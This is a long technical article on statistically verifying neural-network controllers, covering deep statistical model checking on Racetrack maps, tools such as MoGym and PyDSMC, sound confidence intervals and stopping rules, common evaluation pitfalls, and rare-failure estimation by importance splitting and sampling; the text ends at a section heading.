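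The network's result is hard to interpret without comparing it to the optimum. If braking attempts failed half the time, the braking network would stop safely from (6, 3) with a probability of only 0.5³ = 12.5%. But even the best controller would stop safely with a probability of just 39.1%, so most of the crashes would be unavoidable. On Barto-big, too, even the optimal controller can't always reach the goal at this noise level. The comparison slightly disadvantages the network, because it was trained on a less slippery road than the one the controller is optimal for. The gap therefore reflects both the network's weaknesses and the change in conditions.

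Gros and colleagues also used DSMC to examine the training process. On Barto-big, the average reward was highest after 90,000 training episodes, slightly above the value after 70,000, so an engineer with only the training curve would pick the later network. Its probability of reaching the goal, averaged over the whole map, was also higher, but that average hid a drop to below 0.25 in an area near the start of the track.

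Another comparison concerned where training episodes begin. In the example Gros and colleagues give, a network that always started from the start line, where the car will start in use, first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes and received no positive reward until then. A network that started from random points reached the goal soon after training began, because some of those points were close to it.

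The effect was most striking on Ring, where the car can reach the goal by a top or a bottom route. The network trained from the start line happened to find the bottom route first. Training then reinforced that route, and the network never learned to drive the top part of the map. This was immediately visible in the heat map but not in the training curves. The defect may not matter for a car that always starts on the line and takes the bottom route, but it does for a car that could end up anywhere on the track.

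### What the sampling costs

Each network call took between 1 and 4 milliseconds, which Gros and colleagues considered negligible. This time adds up only in long runs, such as when a car drives in circles until the 10,000-step limit and the calls alone would take 10 to 40 seconds. The networks also needed fewer runs than a simple handwritten controller that braked near walls and otherwise accelerated toward the goal, because the handwritten controller took more risks and its results varied more.

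The required number of runs depends mainly on how uncertain the outcome of a single run is. If a run succeeds with probability p, and success is recorded as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so a method that adapts to the variance needs roughly a fifth as many runs at p = 0.95. The braking loop has p = 0.512, so such a method needs almost the maximum number of runs for it.

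Gros and colleagues found that this effect produces an easy-hard-easy pattern over the course of training. Untrained networks crash almost every time and well-trained ones almost always reach the goal, so both are quick to analyze. The networks in between take longest. Analysis time also varies within a single map. For one poorly trained network, the analysis was fast for starting points near the start line, where the network almost never reached the goal, and much slower for those in the first curve, where it sometimes did.

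For the journal version, the group also tested the method on larger models. They divided each cell of Barto-big into N × N smaller ones, up to N = 5, and trained five networks for each size. The number of states rose from a few million to almost 150 million. The time per starting cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, because the runs became longer while their number hardly changed. But a map with N = 5 also has 25 times as many starting cells, so a complete heat map takes far more computing time. The whole scaling study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. The runs are independent, so they can be spread over as many machines as are available.

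### What one track and a small network leave open

The scaling study used a single track shape. Finer cells make the MDP larger, but the bends stay in the same places, and the car meets no traffic, new obstacles or unfamiliar roads. The results are therefore evidence of how sampling effort grows with this kind of model, but not of how well a network trained on one track would drive on another, or of whether the easy-hard-easy pattern would look the same in very different tasks.

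The networks were also small. Gros and colleagues say they had yet to evaluate more complex networks, particularly those that process images. The statistics would remain valid for a network of any size, since they depend only on the recorded 1s and 0s, but the runs might take too long. If a call took 100 milliseconds, a run of 10,000 steps would take almost 17 minutes.

The heat maps have a different limitation, because every run begins at speed 0. A cell may be safe for a car that starts there at rest even though a car arriving at full speed could not avoid a crash. Runs from other cells pass through at higher speeds, but only as often as the network drives that way. In the braking example, the crash probability from v = 0 would be 0 at any distance from the wall, because the network never accelerates. A heat map made this way would show no danger, although the same network crashes almost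 half the time from (6, 3).

### Training and checking on the same model

In the original studies, training and analysis used separate software, so a programmer had to ensure that both implemented the same rules. MoGym, a toolbox published in 2022 by a team that included some of the same researchers, uses one JANI model for both. It presents the model to training algorithms through the interface of OpenAI Gym, at the time the usual way to connect such algorithms to simulators. After training, it passes the network and the model to modes for DSMC. It handles *reach-avoid* properties, which require a run to reach a goal state without first entering certain bad states. Users can also set a reward, normally negative, for choosing an unavailable action, so that the network learns not to stall.

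A JANI model can have several interacting components, and in MoGym the network controls one of them. If another component also leaves a choice open, MoGym picks among the options with equal probability and warns the user. For example, if the model contains a second car that may either yield or pull out, MoGym estimates the crash probability for a driver who is equally likely to do either. A driver who always pulls out could cause far more crashes.

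MoGym's developers tried it on four problems. In one, a car crosses a city with traffic lights. After about a minute of training, the network reached its destination with an estimated probability of 86.57%. No controller can exceed the optimum of 86.45%, but the difference is well within the estimate's error bound of 0.01. On a Racetrack map, after about 22 minutes of training, the best network reached the goal with an estimated probability of 97.30%, against an optimum of 99.99%. Training failed on the other two problems, one about elevators and one about a communication protocol. The developers suspect that the structure of the available actions caused the failures.

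The networks were checked after every 1,000 training episodes. On Racetrack, the training reward was fairly stable toward the end, but the probability of reaching the goal was not. Some networks were close to optimal and others succeeded only about 20% of the time. Frequent checks make it possible to pick a good one. However, choosing the network with the highest estimate also favors those whose sampled runs happened to go well, so the chosen network's estimate tends to be slightly too high. Estimating its probability again from a fresh set of runs removes this bias.

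### Sending the network back to its weak spots

If DSMC can locate the areas where a network drives badly, training can concentrate on them. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), the extended version of a 2021 conference paper, turns this idea into a training method. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, which can stay high even if the network fails in rare but critical situations. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else doesn't solve this problem, because an untrained network in a large model almost never reaches the goal and so gets almost no information to learn from.

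The method interrupts training at regular intervals for an *evaluation stage*. It divides the possible start states into regions, picks one representative state from each, and runs DSMC from there. On Racetrack, a region is a cell of the map. The property can be the one the engineer really cares about, such as reaching the goal without a crash, even while the network continues to learn from points and penalties. Training then resumes with a new emphasis, for which the paper proposes two alternatives:

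- The network gathers more of its new experience in regions where it did badly.
- The network gathers experience as before, but training draws more often on stored experience from the weak regions.

The second alternative uses the *replay buffer*, a standard feature of deep Q-learning that stores past steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Training normally draws steps from the buffer at random, so changing the probability of drawing each step changes what the network learns from.

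In experiments on Racetrack and on MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, evaluation stages made rewards more even across complicated maps and raised the probability of reaching the goal. The benefit depends on how representative the chosen states are, because a car at rest in a cell may need different actions from one crossing it at speed.

DSMC still works as a final test after being used in training. Once the network is fixed, new runs from a given start state give a valid estimate for that state, however the network was trained. But if the final test uses the same representative states that guided the training, the network may do better from those states than from others in the same regions. Testing from other states as well, for instance at other speeds, would show whether it does.

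Gros, Müller and colleagues later extended the training method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*. Their version also uses regret, which measures how far a result falls short of what was achievable, and returns the simulation to earlier states to practice from there. Scherer (2025), in a bachelor's thesis on this method, noted that researchers had so far shown its benefits only in discrete settings. This is a considerable restriction because a real car's position and speed vary continuously.

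The tools have also become easier to apply. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, removes the need for a formal model, so DSMC works with any simulator with the Gymnasium interface, the successor to OpenAI Gym. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists a release of the tool from March 2026 and a compatible version of Racetrack from January.

The cycle of checking and improving can work without sampling or conventional training. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a large language model directly writes the weights of a small policy network. A model checker computes the exact probability that the induced Markov chain satisfies the property, and the language model revises the weights in response. After a fixed number of rounds, the procedure returns the network with the best result.

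## From sampled runs to a bound on the failure probability

In this section, p is the probability that a run fails, meaning that it violates φ, and p̂ is the share of n independent runs that fail. Since p̂ is only an estimate of p, a safety claim also needs a bound on how far p̂ can be from p.

### How many runs are enough

One formula gives a sufficient n for every possible p. Let X be 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other. For any λ > 0, the average of e^(λ(X − p)) is at most e^(λ²/8). Because the runs are independent, the average of the product over n runs is at most e^(nλ²/8). If p̂ exceeds p by ε or more, that product is at least e^(nλε). A positive quantity with average A reaches a level L with probability at most A/L, so

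P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − nλε).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for underestimates. The total error probability is therefore at most δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Okamoto proved this bound in 1959, and Hoeffding later extended it from yes-or-no outcomes to any bounded quantity. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 it gives 18,445 runs. Halving ε quadruples that number, but reducing δ to 0.001 only raises it to 38,005.

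The number of runs the formula requires does not depend on the network or the model. The braking loop with its handful of states needs 18,445 runs, and so does a Racetrack map with 150 million states. The time per run does grow, however. With 50 network calls per run, the calls take about an hour in total at 4 milliseconds each and more than a day at 100 milliseconds each.

Because the one formula covers every p, it requires more runs than necessary. In the noisy braking example, the true crash probability from (6, 3) is 48.8%, and an estimate from 18,445 runs would be off by more than 0.01 only about 0.7% of the time, although the formula allows 5%.

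### Exact limits from the binomial distribution

The number of failures in n runs follows a binomial distribution, which the *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses directly. After k failures, its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of just δ/2. Its lower limit is the value at which k or more would. With no failures the lower limit is 0, and the upper limit u solves

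(1 − u)ⁿ = δ/2.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, u is 0.37%. The Okamoto bound for the same 1,000 runs is 4.3%, nearly twelve times as high.

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for estimating probabilities and advise against the Okamoto bound. The interval is widest when half the runs fail, so an analyst can calculate in advance how many runs suffice in the worst case. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 9,701 runs suffice, little more than half the number the Okamoto bound requires. If failures are rare, the same 9,701 runs give a much narrower interval.

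An analyst who expects few failures can save runs by sampling in two steps. A small first sample, which uses part of δ, gives a rough range for p. The worst case in that range then determines the size of the second sample.

### Sound and approximate intervals

The textbook alternative is the *normal interval*,

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) at 95% confidence.

The normal interval treats p̂ as if it followed a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples with p well away from 0 and 1. In safety work p is usually close to 0, where the approximation is poor. If no run fails, p̂ is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. For a controller that fails in one run in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 runs contains no failure 37% of the time, and the normal interval then excludes the true value. The normal interval is also poor for small samples. For the four braking runs in the previous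 section, three of which ended in a crash, it runs from 33% to 117%. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 19% to 99%, which reflects how little four runs reveal.

Budde and colleagues call a method *sound* if its intervals contain the true value of p at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever p is. Many common methods achieve this only on average over all values of p. An engineer's controller has one particular p, probably near 0, and average coverage doesn't guarantee coverage at that value. The normal interval is unsound in this sense, as are several of its refinements, including the popular Wilson interval.

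These methods are also common in verification software. Budde and colleagues found that five of the eight tools that could estimate a probability from a given number of runs used a sound method by default. Of the ten that could run until they reached a given precision, only two did, and both used the wasteful Okamoto bound. The team has since changed the defaults in modes, the tool used in the original DSMC studies.

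### Averages of rewards

Some requirements concern an average, such as energy used or points earned, rather than a probability. If every run's value lies between known bounds a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

No method is sound for every distribution without known bounds on the reward. Budde and colleagues constructed an example in which the average comes almost entirely from one rare, very large reward. A 95% normal interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most samples of 500 runs did not include the rare reward. A sound method has to allow for values missing from the sample, which is possible only if there is a known limit on how extreme they could be.

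For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW). It bounds the error of the whole distribution at once: with probability 1 − δ, the share of sampled runs at or below any given value differs from the true share by at most

χ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Moving the highest χ of the sampled values down to a gives the lower limit on the average, and moving the lowest χ up to b gives the upper limit.

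For example, Gros and colleagues used PyDSMC, their tool for simulators with the Gymnasium interface, to evaluate a network on the Atari game Breakout, where scores range from 0 to 864. The network's mean score over 10,000 games was 25.81, and χ is about 1.36%. Raising the lowest 1.36% of scores to 864 increases the mean by almost 12 points, while lowering the highest 1.36% to 0 reduces it by only about one. The 95% interval therefore runs from 24.84 to 37.54, whereas Hoeffding's lower limit would have been about 14. Because DKW covers the whole distribution, it also works for measures of bad cases. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) discusses two of these measures, quantiles and CVaR, the average over a worst-case tail.

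### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

An engineer who only needs to know whether p is below a threshold can often stop much earlier. The classic method is Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. For a threshold of 1%, choose a value on either side, say 0.5% and 1.5%. Start with the number 1, and after each run multiply it by

(probability of this outcome if p = 1.5%) / (probability of this outcome if p = 0.5%).

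Each failure triples the number, and each safe run reduces it by about 1%. If the number reaches 20, p is judged too high, and if it falls to 1/20, p is judged low enough. If p is really 0.5%, the number averages 1 at every step, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The same argument in reverse limits the probability of wrongly judging p low enough to 5%.

The test ends after 297 runs if none of them fails, and it reaches the opposite verdict if three of the first 30 fail. If p is exactly 0.5%, the test takes about 600 runs on average. Its guarantee does not cover values of p between 0.5% and 1.5%, the *indifference region*, and it gives a verdict but no estimate of p. Budde and colleagues count the test as sound if the user accepts the indifference region as its margin of error.

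A *relative* error makes more sense when the size of the answer is unknown. An absolute margin of 0.01 says little about a failure probability of 0.001, whereas a relative margin of 10% means ±0.0001. *EBStop*, an algorithm based on the empirical Bernstein inequality, is designed for this case. For a fixed n, the half-width is

s √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) + 3(b − a) ln(3/δ)/n,

where s is the standard deviation in the sample. EBStop updates this after every run, with a small share of δ reserved for each update, and stops once the interval is narrow enough relative to the mean. Low variance therefore saves runs. But rare failures remain expensive: even a normal approximation needs about 380,000 runs to measure p = 0.001 to within 10%. If p is 0, EBStop never stops, because no margin is small relative to zero.

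### Looking at the results too often

It is tempting to build a stopping rule from an ordinary interval: draw some runs, compute the interval, and continue until it looks good enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain why this breaks the guarantee. A 95% interval is reliable at a sample size chosen in advance, but here the data choose the sample size. With ten equally spaced checks, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19% rather than 5%. For the usual kinds of interval, Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the checks continued forever and the promised error were small enough, some interval would miss the true value with certainty for at least one value of p. (Even a single miss matters if the rule might stop there.)

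A rule that recomputes the confidence interval after each run and stops once it is narrow enough tends to stop when the estimated failure probability is too low. The interval's width depends on the estimate p̂, so a sample with unusually few failures gives an unusually narrow interval. Budde and colleagues tested this rule with normal intervals in experiments on average rewards in 44 benchmark cases. In 16 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value significantly less than 95% of the time, and in the worst case only 72% of the time. Replacing the normal interval with Clopper-Pearson does not fix the rule.

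Researchers have made this mistake too. Kueffner and colleagues, who study the harder problem in which the MDP's transition probabilities are themselves unknown, list seven earlier approaches that alternated between sampling and computing intervals. Six of them reused the full δ at every round, which invalidates their correctness proofs.

The simplest solution is to fix n in advance and check the results once. An analyst who wants to check ten times can use δ/10 for each check, which raises Okamoto's 18,445 runs to 29,958. A *confidence sequence* is more flexible because it lets the analyst check after every run. It is a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with probability at least 1 − δ. One construction modifies Wald's test. The analyst assigns a stake of 1 to each candidate value q of the failure probability. Before each run, the analyst uses the earlier runs to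 estimate the probability of each outcome. After the run, the analyst multiplies each stake by the estimated probability of the actual outcome divided by its probability under q. If q is the true value, its expected stake stays at 1, so the stake ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The current interval consists of the candidates whose stakes have never reached 1/δ. These intervals are a little wider than one-time intervals from the same data, which seems acceptable. On their own task, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best tool needed.

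### Three controlled machines

Repeated checking also affects an early application of these methods to neural controllers. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested three simulated machines:

- An underpowered car had to swing itself to the top of a hill within a time limit. Its network had layers of 25 and 15 units.
- A two-legged robot had to walk a given distance in five seconds without falling, drifting sideways or tilting by more than 45°. Its network had two layers of 400 units, which put it beyond the exhaustive verification tools of the time.
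- A controller with seven hidden layers of five units had to hold a magnet at a randomly chosen height above an electromagnet. The accumulated position error had to stay below a limit for five seconds.

Zarei and colleagues wrote the requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time, such as "the position exceeds 0.6 at some moment in the first ten seconds". They randomized the start states or, for the magnet, the target heights, so the probabilities depend on the distributions they chose for these.

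For each requirement they tested several thresholds, at error levels of 1% and 5%, and repeated each test 100 times. The tests needed between 2 and 330 runs on average and took less than a minute. Their answers narrow each probability down to a range:

| System | Requirement | Probability of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Car | at the top within 4 seconds | below 30% |
| Car | at the top within 7 seconds | 30% to 60% |
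| Car | at the top within 10 seconds | 60% to 90% |
| Robot | walks farther than 2.4 | 88% to 98% |
| Robot | walks farther than 3.0 | 80% to 88% |
| Magnet | error below 1.00, or below 1.05 | below 50% |
| Magnet | error below 1.10 | 50% to 70% |

These ranges require interpretation because the published answers do not match the published text. According to the text, the car reaches the top within 10 seconds with a probability above 90%. But if "true" in the results meant "above the threshold", the probability would be above 90% but not above 30%, which is impossible. The answers for the car and the magnet make sense only if "true" means "below the threshold", which is also how the question is worded in the algorithm. For the robot, the column of required probabilities must contain permitted failure rates, since otherwise the robot would be more likely to walk a longer distance than a shorter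 one.

The algorithm computes a Clopper-Pearson error level after each batch of runs and stops when the level is low enough. Zarei and colleagues present the lack of an indifference region as an advantage over Wald's test, and cite a theorem that the error stays below the chosen level. But the algorithm reuses the full error level at every check, so repeated checks can push the overall error above that level, especially when the true probability is close to the threshold. In the hardest magnet test, 8 of 100 repetitions at the 5% level disagreed with the majority. This is weak evidence of a flaw, because a method with a true error rate of 5% would produce 8 or more errors about 13% of the time. Most of the other tests had thresholds far from the true probability, where even a flawed stopping rule rarely gives the wrong answer. A confidence sequence would control the error without an indifference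 region, but it would need more runs.

### Training curves and separate evaluations

A network's training curve, which shows the average reward of recent training episodes, can be a misleading measure of performance, though researchers in reinforcement learning usually rely on it. Gros and colleagues built PyDSMC partly to show this. During training on several standard tasks, including Racetrack and a small grid world, they repeatedly paused to evaluate the current network on separate runs. The training and evaluation curves mostly lay outside each other's 95% intervals. They also peaked at different times, so a network picked at the peak of the training curve performed substantially worse than the best one available.

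The gap is expected because the network tries random actions during training in order to learn, and it keeps changing while the curve averages over its recent episodes. When a curve combines several training runs, its shaded band often shows how much those runs differ rather than the uncertainty about any one network. Gros and colleagues found cases in which the two curves agreed, but these were rare and had to be searched for. Evaluating after every learning step takes too much computation for routine use, so they recommend evaluating at regular intervals.

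PyDSMC chooses a statistical method from the user's description of the property:

| Quantity | Setting | Sound method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | fixed number of runs | Clopper-Pearson | normal |
| Probability | target precision | Clopper-Pearson (absolute), EBStop (relative) | repeated normal intervals |
| Bounded average | fixed number of runs | DKW | Student's t |
| Bounded average | target precision | Hoeffding (absolute), EBStop (relative) | repeated Student's t |
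| Unbounded average | either | none | Student's t, once or repeated |

The Student's t interval is the normal interval with a correction for small samples. The standard methods are the default because they are familiar and need fewer runs, so a user who wants a sound result has to request one.

Gros and colleagues demonstrated the tool on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Selected result | Time |
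|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | cross a grid with moving obstacles | reaches the goal in 49% of runs | 45 min |
| MountainCar | drive up a hill | reaches the top in all runs | 3 min |
| ProcGrid Traffic Gym | drive along a random track | goal in 84%, crash in 8% | 2 min |
| Breakout | Atari game | mean score 25.81 | 10 h 38 min |
| Ant | walk on four legs | mean length 780 steps | 33 min |
| Half Cheetah | run on two legs | negative total reward in 0.9% | 2 min |
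| Humanoid | walk on two legs | mean length 937 steps | 12 min |
| Humanoid Standup | stand up | mean total reward 146,414 | 2 min |

Checking several properties can help explain a result that checking one can't. The Minigrid network had a poor average reward, reached the goal about half the time and never seemed to collide. Its runs were also long, so Gros and colleagues concluded that it often stood still until the step limit.

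The reported normal interval for collisions runs from 0.0 to 0.0 and reached the target precision at 1,000 runs. If none of those runs contained a collision, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit was 0.37%, well within the requested margin of 2.5 percentage points. Stopping there did no harm, but the reported interval suggests a certainty that no sample can provide. The evaluation continued to roughly 249,000 runs because other properties needed more samples. If none of these runs contained a collision either, the upper limit would still be above zero, at about 0.0015%.

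### When the stated bounds are wrong

The traffic benchmark contains a more serious inconsistency. Gros and colleagues give the possible total reward of a run as −100 to 150, but they report a mean of 208.79, with an interval from 203.56 to 214.0. Under the reward rules, a driver can collect 100 points for subgoals and another 150 at the goal line, so the maximum should be 250. The other results are consistent with this maximum. If 84% of runs earn 250 points, they contribute 210 to the mean, and crashes and partly completed runs change that by only a few points.

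The range may just be a misprint. But if the tool received it as an input, EBStop's guarantee does not apply, even though the method is sound. The effect on the result here would probably be small, because most of the interval's width comes from the sample's variance. The effect would be larger with Hoeffding's formula, which for a margin of 5 points would give 4,612 runs with the wrong range and 9,038 with the right one.

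Wrong bounds are most dangerous when they exclude a rare disaster. For example, a controller that earns 1 point in a normal run but loses 10,000 points in one run in 10,000 has an average score of about 0. A sample of 1,000 runs contains no disaster 90% of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality with stated bounds of 0 and 1 then puts the average above 0.95.

Reward bounds that are too wide keep the guarantee valid but increase the number of runs needed. For MountainCar, Gros and colleagues give a minimum total reward of −999. Each step subtracts at most 0.1 points and a run has at most 999 steps, so −99.9 would have been a valid minimum. The rewards hardly varied, yet EBStop needed 31,000 runs because the term with b − a, the width of the reward range, dominated its formula. The tighter bound would have cut the number of runs to roughly a fifth.

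The user has to work out the bounds from the reward rules, and PyDSMC can't check them, so a mistake can easily go unnoticed. The usage example that Gros and colleagues publish with the package, for instance, sets bounds of 0 and 864, the range of Breakout scores, but then loads Half Cheetah, where the total reward can be negative.

### Choosing the best of many networks

Even a sound method with true bounds can mislead if the analyst applies it to a selected sample. Suppose 50 checkpoints (versions of a network saved at different stages of training) all fail with probability 2%. An engineer evaluates each on 1,000 runs and keeps the one with the fewest failures. About 64% of the time, the chosen checkpoint has 11 failures or fewer, so its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 1.96% or lower and misses the true 2%. For any single checkpoint named in advance, the interval would miss at most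 5% of the time. As with MoGym's checkpoints, fresh runs remove the bias, but only if the engineer doesn't choose again if the results are poor.

Testing many properties of one network creates more chances for error, as does estimating many cells of a heat map. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the usual remedy for the many transition probabilities of an MDP, which is to divide δ by the number of estimates. The error probabilities then add up to at most δ, even if all the estimates use the same runs. For twenty properties, this raises the number of runs required by Okamoto's bound from 18,445 to 33,424, which is less than double. The PyDSMC evaluation gives each property its own δ of 5%, so for five properties of one network, the guaranteed confidence that all five results are correct is only 75%. Dividing δ also works for checkpoints, if the engineer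 counts every checkpoint evaluated and not just the one selected.

### Runs that are copies, and runs that never finish

All of these formulas require independent runs. A simulator draws its random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and two runs with the same seed, start state and network are identical. If eight parallel simulators share a seed, 1,000 runs contain only 125 different ones. If no run fails, the correct upper limit is then 2.9% rather than 0.37%. PyDSMC's helper function avoids this by giving every parallel simulator its own seed.

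Training and simulation both use random seeds, which are easy to confuse. Evaluating ten trained networks on 1,000 runs each yields plenty of data about those networks, but the sample size for a claim about the training method is ten. If each training run had a one-in-ten chance of producing a dangerous network, there would still be a 35% chance that none of the ten was dangerous.

Discarding runs that are unfinished at a time limit is a subtler form of selection, which can bias the sample even if nobody has looked at the results. Suppose crashes happen after about 10 steps and safe runs take 100. If an analyst starts 1,000 runs in parallel and stops them all after 50 steps, every completed run will have crashed. In a task where failures develop slowly, discarding the unfinished runs makes the controller look safer than it is.

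It is better to keep the unfinished runs and allow for both outcomes. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 5 crashes, 975 safe endings and 20 runs that reach the step limit. The lower limit should count only the 5 crashes, and the upper limit should count all 25 runs that didn't end safely. With δ/2 on each side, the Clopper-Pearson limits on the crash probability are 0.16% and 3.7%. Dropping the 20 unfinished runs would give an upper limit of 1.2%, which holds only if those runs would have crashed no more often than the rest.

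## Failures too rare to meet by plain sampling

A controller that fails once in a million runs will almost certainly look flawless in a test of 10,000. Suppose n independent runs all succeed. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁶, an engineer needs

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 3 million runs. Even that number is enough only if no run fails. If p were really 5 × 10⁻⁷, comfortably below the limit, 3 million runs would still include a failure 78% of the time, and the engineer would need more runs to support the claim.

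Measuring p takes more runs. The standard error of the estimate, as a share of p, is about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% takes n = 100/p runs, which produce 100 failures on average. At p = 10⁻⁶, that is 100 million runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,800 runs, for a learned policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot. Even at this higher rate, 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. At the same rate, 50 trials on a physical robot would have about a 98% chance of producing no failures.

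### From runs to miles and hours

Safety targets are usually stated per unit of distance or time rather than per run. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cites a human accident rate of about 1.5 per 100 million miles as the figure a self-driving car should beat. A rate this low fits fatal accidents; ordinary collisions are far more common. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the cited rate equals 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. A one-minute run covers half a mile, so the probability of an accident per run must be below 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. To support the claim that a car meets this limit, plain sampling would need 400 million runs without an accident, or about 760 years of simulated driving.

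For a constant rate r per hour and runs of T hours, the conversion is

p = 1 − e^(−rT) ≈ rT.

The failure rate may not be constant during a run, however. Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can build up in a closed loop until they cause a violation late in the run. A single one-hour run might reveal such failures, which sixty one-minute runs would miss.

The conversion also assumes that the runs resemble ordinary driving. If each run simulates one emergency stop, the hourly rate is p times the number of emergency stops per hour. A controller that fails once per million stops and makes 20 stops an hour has a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 44 times the human figure above.

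Estimating a system's failure probability from the network's error rate on single calls is riskier still. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyzes an aircraft's emergency braking system in which a neural network detects a sign in camera images. It models a missed sign as a random failure with a fixed probability per image. If the network misses the sign in 1% of images, independently, it misses ten in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰. But successive images of the same sign look much alike, so a network that misses the sign in the first may well miss it in all ten, and the probability could be close to 1%.

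### Reaching a failure in stages

*Importance splitting* divides a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. In a variant of the braking example, the controller brakes at every step, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. The vehicle starts at d = 4 and v = 1. One successful attempt stops it, and each failed attempt moves it one unit closer to the wall. It crashes only after five failures in a row, so p = 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵.

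*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version with fixed levels. Applied to the vehicle, it works as follows:

1. Choose a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, and a series of levels for that score. Here the levels are gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and then the crash.
2. Start 1,000 runs. Stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends safely, and save the full state of the simulator for those that reach the level.
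3. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and see how many reach the next level.
4. Repeat this up to the last level, then multiply the five shares.

If 91, 104, 88, 97 and 103 runs get through, the estimate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 17% too low. An error of this size is typical, because each share has a relative variance of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009, which gives the product a relative error of √(1.009⁵ − 1), or about 21%. With 5,000 plain runs, the relative error would be about 450%, and 95% of such samples would contain no crash. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to reduce the relative error to 21%.

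This case is ideal because every run that reaches a level is in the same state. In most systems the saved states differ, and many later runs may descend from a few early ones, in which case the formula overstates the estimate's precision. For a recurrent network, the saved state must also include the network's hidden state.

Restarting a run with fresh random numbers helps only if chance acts during the run. If only the start state is random, the restarted runs are copies of the original. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual alternative, which is to make small random changes to the inputs of runs that reached a level and keep the changed runs that still reach it. The precision of the estimate then depends on how well these changes explore the region beyond the level.

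A poor score can also waste most of the simulation effort. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) defines a good score as one that is higher in states from which the rare event is more likely. When speeds vary, a score based on the gap d alone does not meet this definition. A vehicle at (1, 1) is near the wall but crashes only after two failed attempts to brake, while a vehicle at (5, 4) is farther away but can no longer stop. The margin d − v(v − 1)/2 is 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, so it correctly ranks the second as more dangerous.

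With a neural controller, even a score based on correct physics can produce misleading estimates, because it ignores the network's own mistakes. Suppose that, with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵, glare in the first camera image makes the network accelerate into the wall, which raises the true crash probability to 4 × 10⁻⁵. The first 1,000 runs contain no glare crash 97% of the time, and the later stages only restart runs in which the brakes failed, so the estimate is usually still about 10⁻⁵. In the other 3% of cases it is near 10⁻³. The average over many repetitions of the procedure is correct, but a single estimate is usually about a quarter of the true value.

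### Making failures common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* changes the probabilities in the simulator so that more runs fail, then gives each run a weight that corrects for the change. The altered distribution is the *proposal*. A run's weight is its *likelihood ratio*,

w = (probability of the run in the original model) / (probability of the run under the proposal).

The estimate of p is the average of w over all runs, with safe runs counted as 0.

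If the simulator makes the vehicle's brakes fail half the time, one run in 32 ends in a crash. Each crash has weight (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032, so the average weight per run is 0.00032/32 = 10⁻⁵, which is the true crash probability. With 5,000 runs the relative error is about 8%. If the simulator made the brakes fail every time, every run would crash with a weight of 10⁻⁵, and the error would be zero.

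That proposal is perfect only because we know the cause of every crash. If the vehicle could also crash by skidding when the brakes work, a simulator in which the brakes always fail would miss those crashes. The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal gives some probability to every failure that the original model allows.

Importance sampling does not require access to the network's internals, because the terms for the controller and the dynamics cancel in the weight w, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) show in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. The weight is then a product of one ratio per step, the original probability of the random disturbance divided by its altered probability. In long runs this product can vary so much that a few runs with huge weights dominate the estimate. For example, if each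 ratio has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.05, and the steps are independent, the mean square of the product after 200 steps is about 17,000.

### A small, confident and wrong estimate

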